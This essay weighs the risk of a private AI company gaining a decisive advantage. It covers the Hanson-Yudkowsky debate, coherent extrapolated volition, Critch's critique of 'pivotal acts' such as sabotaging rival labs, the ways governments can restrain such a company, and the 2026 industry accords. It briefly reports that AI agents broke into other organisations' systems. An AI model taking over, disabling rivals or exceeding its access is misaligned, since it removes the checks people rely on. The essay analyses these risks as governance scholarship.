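A company might build a decisive technology before any government did. Private laboratories develop the most advanced American AI, so the first lone holder could be OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or just the few people inside one of them who could give the system orders. Nobody elected those people, and most Americans would then be non-holders too, with no more power to remove the company's chief executive than Canadians have to remove an American president.

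Unlike a state, a company is subject to a government. Police can arrest its directors, judges can freeze its accounts and soldiers can occupy its data centres, and it has no nuclear weapons to deter them. This makes a company easier to restrain than a state, as long as it is weaker than its government. But a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense would let it overpower the government too, so officials would have to act before it gained one.

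The groups at risk would want government officials to do different things. Rival companies fear bankruptcy and might be content with a share of the market. American citizens fear losing control of their country, and would be safer if Congress and the courts could overrule the company. China fears the American government at least as much as any American company, so it might feel less safe if that government took over the technology.

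### Hanson and Yudkowsky on winning everything

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether a small group could use AI to overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and comments. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which invents tools that help it invent better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries.

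The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which introduced the public to the computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart wanted to use computers to make better computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a project's output could improve the project itself, and he expected an AI that redesigned its own mind to improve far faster than Engelbart's team had.

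Hanson's post *Total Tech Wars*, of 29 November, was about how people would react to such a project. Yudkowsky had imagined a state with a one-day lead in simulated researchers. The state could publish its methods, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a better trick. Carl Shulman, who also took part in the debate, thought any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would probably nationalise a private company in the lead.

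Hanson replied that people can see any new technology as a war. Those who believe the other side wants total victory will stop cooperating with it, tolerate little dissent at home and put everything into winning. He called total war a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. He wanted the companies to seek profits for their shareholders and to let themselves depend on one another. He accepted that good evidence of other people's warlike plans might force people to respond in kind, but warned against careless talk that creates such evidence.

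Yudkowsky objected that one competitor could win everything without any fighting. He argued that if progress is smooth enough, nobody can dominate, even if everyone keeps secrets. If progress is somewhat steeper, a competitor that hoards its discoveries can pull ahead for good, but sharing prevents this. Progress may also have cliffs, where one more discovery lets somebody take over the world, however much everyone has shared before. He thought that beliefs could be self-fulfilling only when progress is steep but has no cliffs, and that AI had cliffs.

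The next day, in *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky borrowed Bostrom's term *singleton*, meaning a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. This could be a superintelligence, a world government, or even a system that people controlled by majority vote. He argued that having the option to become a singleton does not determine what the holder will do, and that some possible holders would leave everyone else alone. He abhorred the alternative of many powerful agents able to attack one another, because they would waste vast resources on defence and nobody could stop a sadist from torturing captives in private.

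Yudkowsky then asked Hanson for a "line of retreat", meaning a plan for what to do if one project really could leap ahead. Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight for himself or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky thought Hanson should instead ask how to avoid a war in that situation. He gave the example of advocating regulations to slow AI down while people improved human abilities, though he did not endorse this.

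Hanson answered that announcing a plan for your AI to take over the world sounds like a declaration of total war. Yudkowsky replied that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket, and that his project had not yet attacked anyone. Hanson said that a human foot might seem like total war to an ant even if the human was hardly trying, but that a human who openly meant to squash the ant and underestimated its ability to respond could get badly hurt. So a project that could not take over the world might still start a serious conflict by saying that it would.

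Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than it appears from their debate. Hanson accepted that if nobody could stop all the other attempts, the only reasonable strategy would be to try to be first with an AI whose aims one really knew. He mainly doubted that an AI would advance as fast as he took Yudkowsky to expect, from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week. But he never said what outsiders should do if such a leap did happen, except fight the leader or join its coalition.

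Yudkowsky did not explain how outsiders could tell a benevolent project from a selfish one, and a project that has harmed nobody may still seek unchecked power. Hanson's warning about other people's beliefs is especially relevant to a company, because a frightened government could crush a company much more easily than it could crush another state.

### A superintelligence that works for everyone

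Yudkowsky had already proposed an aim for superintelligence that was meant to give nobody a reason to fight over it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is really in box B. A friend who wanted to help would consider what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

The superintelligence would estimate what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where those wishes agreed, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. A strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent. The system could also rewrite itself, replace itself or shut down based on those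 wishes, so the programmers would supply only a starting point. Yudkowsky soon had second thoughts about building in the rules for weighing agreement, and said in the essay itself that it was already obsolete.

Yudkowsky thought the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. To show why even enemies might accept this, he imagined al-Qaeda terrorists building a superintelligence who were careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew doing the same work. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. They would have to tell him to distrust his present opinions and take everyone's wishes into account, and then follow that advice themselves. Yudkowsky hoped that projects this cautious would find nothing to fight over, but admitted that he did not know.

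The proposal would still leave the programmers with great influence. Yudkowsky conceded that they choose the starting point, that different reasonable starting points might lead to different futures, and that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He also defended starting with everyone's wishes together instead of granting each person a separate wish. He argued that the combined system could later choose to give individuals full control, but people with separate wishes could not later redesign the rules between them. Under the combined system, someone who feared the majority would have to hope that it would be tolerant after reflection.

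A harder problem is that the system might overrule what people say they want now. Yudkowsky would not believe "a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition when Fred himself protests". He thought different precautions applied to a machine, since people are bad at working out what others would want and too inclined to meddle. He also intended the machine to change course if people would be horrified on reflection. But Brazilians who objected to its decisions would have only the company's word that wiser Brazilians would approve. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it. Outsiders would then have to trust both the judge and whoever appointed the judge.

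The plan also counts people's wishes and gives governments no say of their own. A ruling party that expected its subjects to reject it once they knew more would have a strong reason to stop the system from starting. So the plan would remove the motive to fight only for those willing to accept a result that went against them. In any case, the plan is not available yet. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents it as an aim for those who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced system with complicated goals, and no developer has good grounds for such confidence today.

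### One group acting on the world's behalf

Some people in AI safety hoped the first group with safe and very capable AI would take the more forceful step of using it to shut down every other project. They call a single, world-changing step like this a *pivotal act*. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, criticised the idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). The methods he was criticising included hacking into competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, running mass media campaigns against them and threatening them until they stopped.

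The argument for such an act is that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group lets others continue, one of them will probably build an AI that does. Critch accepts both points, though he would say that the world, not the first group, lets the others continue. He denies that the first group must therefore stop the others itself. Before it had such powerful AI, it would probably have developed other surprising capabilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously. Those outsiders could then help regulate everybody.

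Critch thinks a company does harm merely by planning a pivotal act. Staff who leave for competitors will tell them about the plan, and the competitors will race harder and fear for their own safety. The company will also need employees who are willing to oppose the rest of the world, and they may come to distrust one another. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch's follow-up from the same year, adds that an employee willing to violate other people's property for the greater good might also steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

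Even if every company means well, one of them may be wrong. Suppose five companies could each shut down the others, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to do so. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 41 per cent. Requiring three of the five to agree would cut the chance of a mistaken shutdown to under 1 per cent, although it could also delay a shutdown that was needed.

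Critch wants humanity to have some means of disabling runaway AI, but he would have many companies and states build and install it. His example is a far more secure internet, along with devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable equipment running rogue AI. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had earlier written of burning all the world's GPUs (the chips that run AI), and he said he used that phrase to be frank about how frightening such measures are, whereas vague plans only sound less frightening.

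His questions are fair, because a country that refused to install the devices would face coercion whether one institution or fifty had designed them. Another commenter asked what a system in the United States would do if it suspected a rogue AI in China or Russia. But Critch's approach would be an improvement for most outsiders, because they could bargain with some of the many participants, and one company's mistake would be less likely to decide the outcome.

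### Why a company's word is not enough

Foreign governments would have to trust both the company and the government above it. Suppose Beijing is 90 per cent confident that an American company would never misuse its technology, and 80 per cent confident that Washington would not seize and misuse it. If the two risks are independent, Beijing can be only 72 per cent confident of being safe. Being more honest would not let the company raise the second figure much. If the company could build a system that served everyone and that no president could redirect, Washington would gain little by seizing it. But Washington would then have a reason to intervene before the company switched the system on.

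A company's own commitments may also change with its managers, investors or business interests. OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed that an exclusivity clause would end when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence. They dropped those terms in April 2026, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. That September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". The companies did nothing improper by renegotiating their own contract, but a foreign government should expect other private arrangements about advanced AI to be as easy to change.

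### What a government could lawfully do

Governments have several ways to restrain a company without breaking their own laws. These methods differ most in who would end up with the technology.

| Response | What the government does | Who controls the technology afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Requires outside experts to check the company's safeguards | The company |
| Compelled access | Makes the company open its system to officials or competitors | The company and anyone else who may use the system |
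| Competition law | Blocks mergers, or breaks the company up | Several companies, if each gets a working copy |
| Licensing | Bans development without a permit | The permit holders, within limits set by the licensing agency |
| Public takeover | Buys or seizes the company or its AI | The government |

Audits are the easiest check to introduce because they leave the company in charge. An auditor can report that a safeguard is missing but usually cannot stop anyone from using the system. An auditor paid by the company also has a reason to avoid criticizing it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

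Officials could learn far more through compelled access. But an intelligence agency that could use the system, and not only examine it, would become a second holder, perhaps without voters knowing. Giving competitors access would spread the power more widely. A 1956 settlement required the telephone company AT&T to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, to most American companies for free. That helped many industries, but a similar order for an AI that could cripple power grids would give more companies the ability to do so.

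Hanson listed competition law among the things that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. He thought leaks of information and shared technical standards also narrow the gap, and companies may be less troubled by losing if they own large shares in one another. Suppose the winner of a race earns 100 and the loser nothing. If the owners of the two companies had swapped 40 per cent of their shares beforehand, the winner's original owners would receive 60 and the loser's 40, so winning would be worth only 20 more than losing. The swap would protect the losers only while a court could make the winner pay, and it would do nothing for people without shares.

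Breaking up a company is slow. The American government sued AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. A break-up is also less useful against an AI company than a telephone company, because each successor could keep a full copy of the AI system. The successors might restrain one another, but each could still threaten a country such as Brazil.

Licensing can prevent dangerous work before it begins. But if only the leading company can afford to meet the conditions, the licensing agency will create the monopoly it was supposed to prevent. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer protection agency, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat". The warning applies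 to companies that already have a lead, but it is not an argument against rules that smaller companies could also meet.

A public takeover would do most to protect the government from the company. It would also give citizens some control, through Congress and elections, that they would not have over a private owner. But it would give the technology to the institution that already controls the army. China, already worried about the company, could then face a sole holder that also has nuclear weapons. Seizure may also be legally difficult. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

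Dividing control would protect more people. The company could run the system, a public agency could approve each dangerous use, and outside inspectors, some of them foreign, could report to Congress and to other governments. No participant could then lawfully use the technology alone. Congress would have to set this up while the company still needed to obey the law, and would have to protect the inspectors from dismissal by the company or the president.

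### The assurances of 2026

American AI companies tried to reassure outsiders in several ways in 2026. But no company has a decisive strategic advantage, and several close competitors remain subject to the same courts and regulators, so their conduct is only weak evidence of what one of them would do if it could ignore everyone else.

In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of cyber capability. According to ITmedia NEWS (2026), OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Selected cybersecurity customers received Astra first. Other paying customers were to follow, but Gulf News reported that those on the free tier or the cheapest paid plan would not get it. On 5 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber,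 a version of Astra for vulnerability research, the search for weaknesses in software. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as built to keep that research in scope.

These limits make sense as protection against criminals, and releasing everything to everyone would be worse. But they restrict OpenAI's customers far more than OpenAI itself, which still has the full model. They also let a private company decide which banks and hospitals get the best defences first. A Brazilian hospital would have more reason to accept a refusal if OpenAI published its criteria and let an independent body hear appeals.

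Also in September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported. People who are there every day can see experiments as they happen, and are harder to mislead than auditors who visit once a year. How much they can reassure anyone else depends on who chooses them, what they may publish and whether the company can dismiss them, which it would be most tempted to do when they had found something alarming.

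On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. President Trump ordered his officials the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. The title therefore does not mean that anyone has built superintelligence in the usual sense. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

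- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- outside auditors
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs

The accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation. Baker Botts reports that some commentators have questioned how strict and clear the controls are, and that the controls do not appear to apply to the wider AI industry. The signatories are all American, and none of the four layers gives a foreign government or an excluded company a right to see the results.

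American officials have also used powers that do not depend on the companies' consent. The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies and is expected to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how existing liability laws could apply to these companies. This gives Critch's argument some support, because outsiders who had been reluctant to regulate responded within months after companies disclosed in the summer that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. But they mostly asked the companies to supervise themselves, which would be far too weak a response to a company on the verge of a decisive lead.

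The six companies met administration officials again on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they would set minimum standards for their internal controls and aim to have their board committees meet. Some auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are settled. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question still matters because the accord lets companies choose their own auditors.

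At the December meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Brazilian banks depend on cryptography too, and unless the AI companies publish enough detail for Brazilian experts to check that view, the banks have to take Washington's and the companies' word for it.
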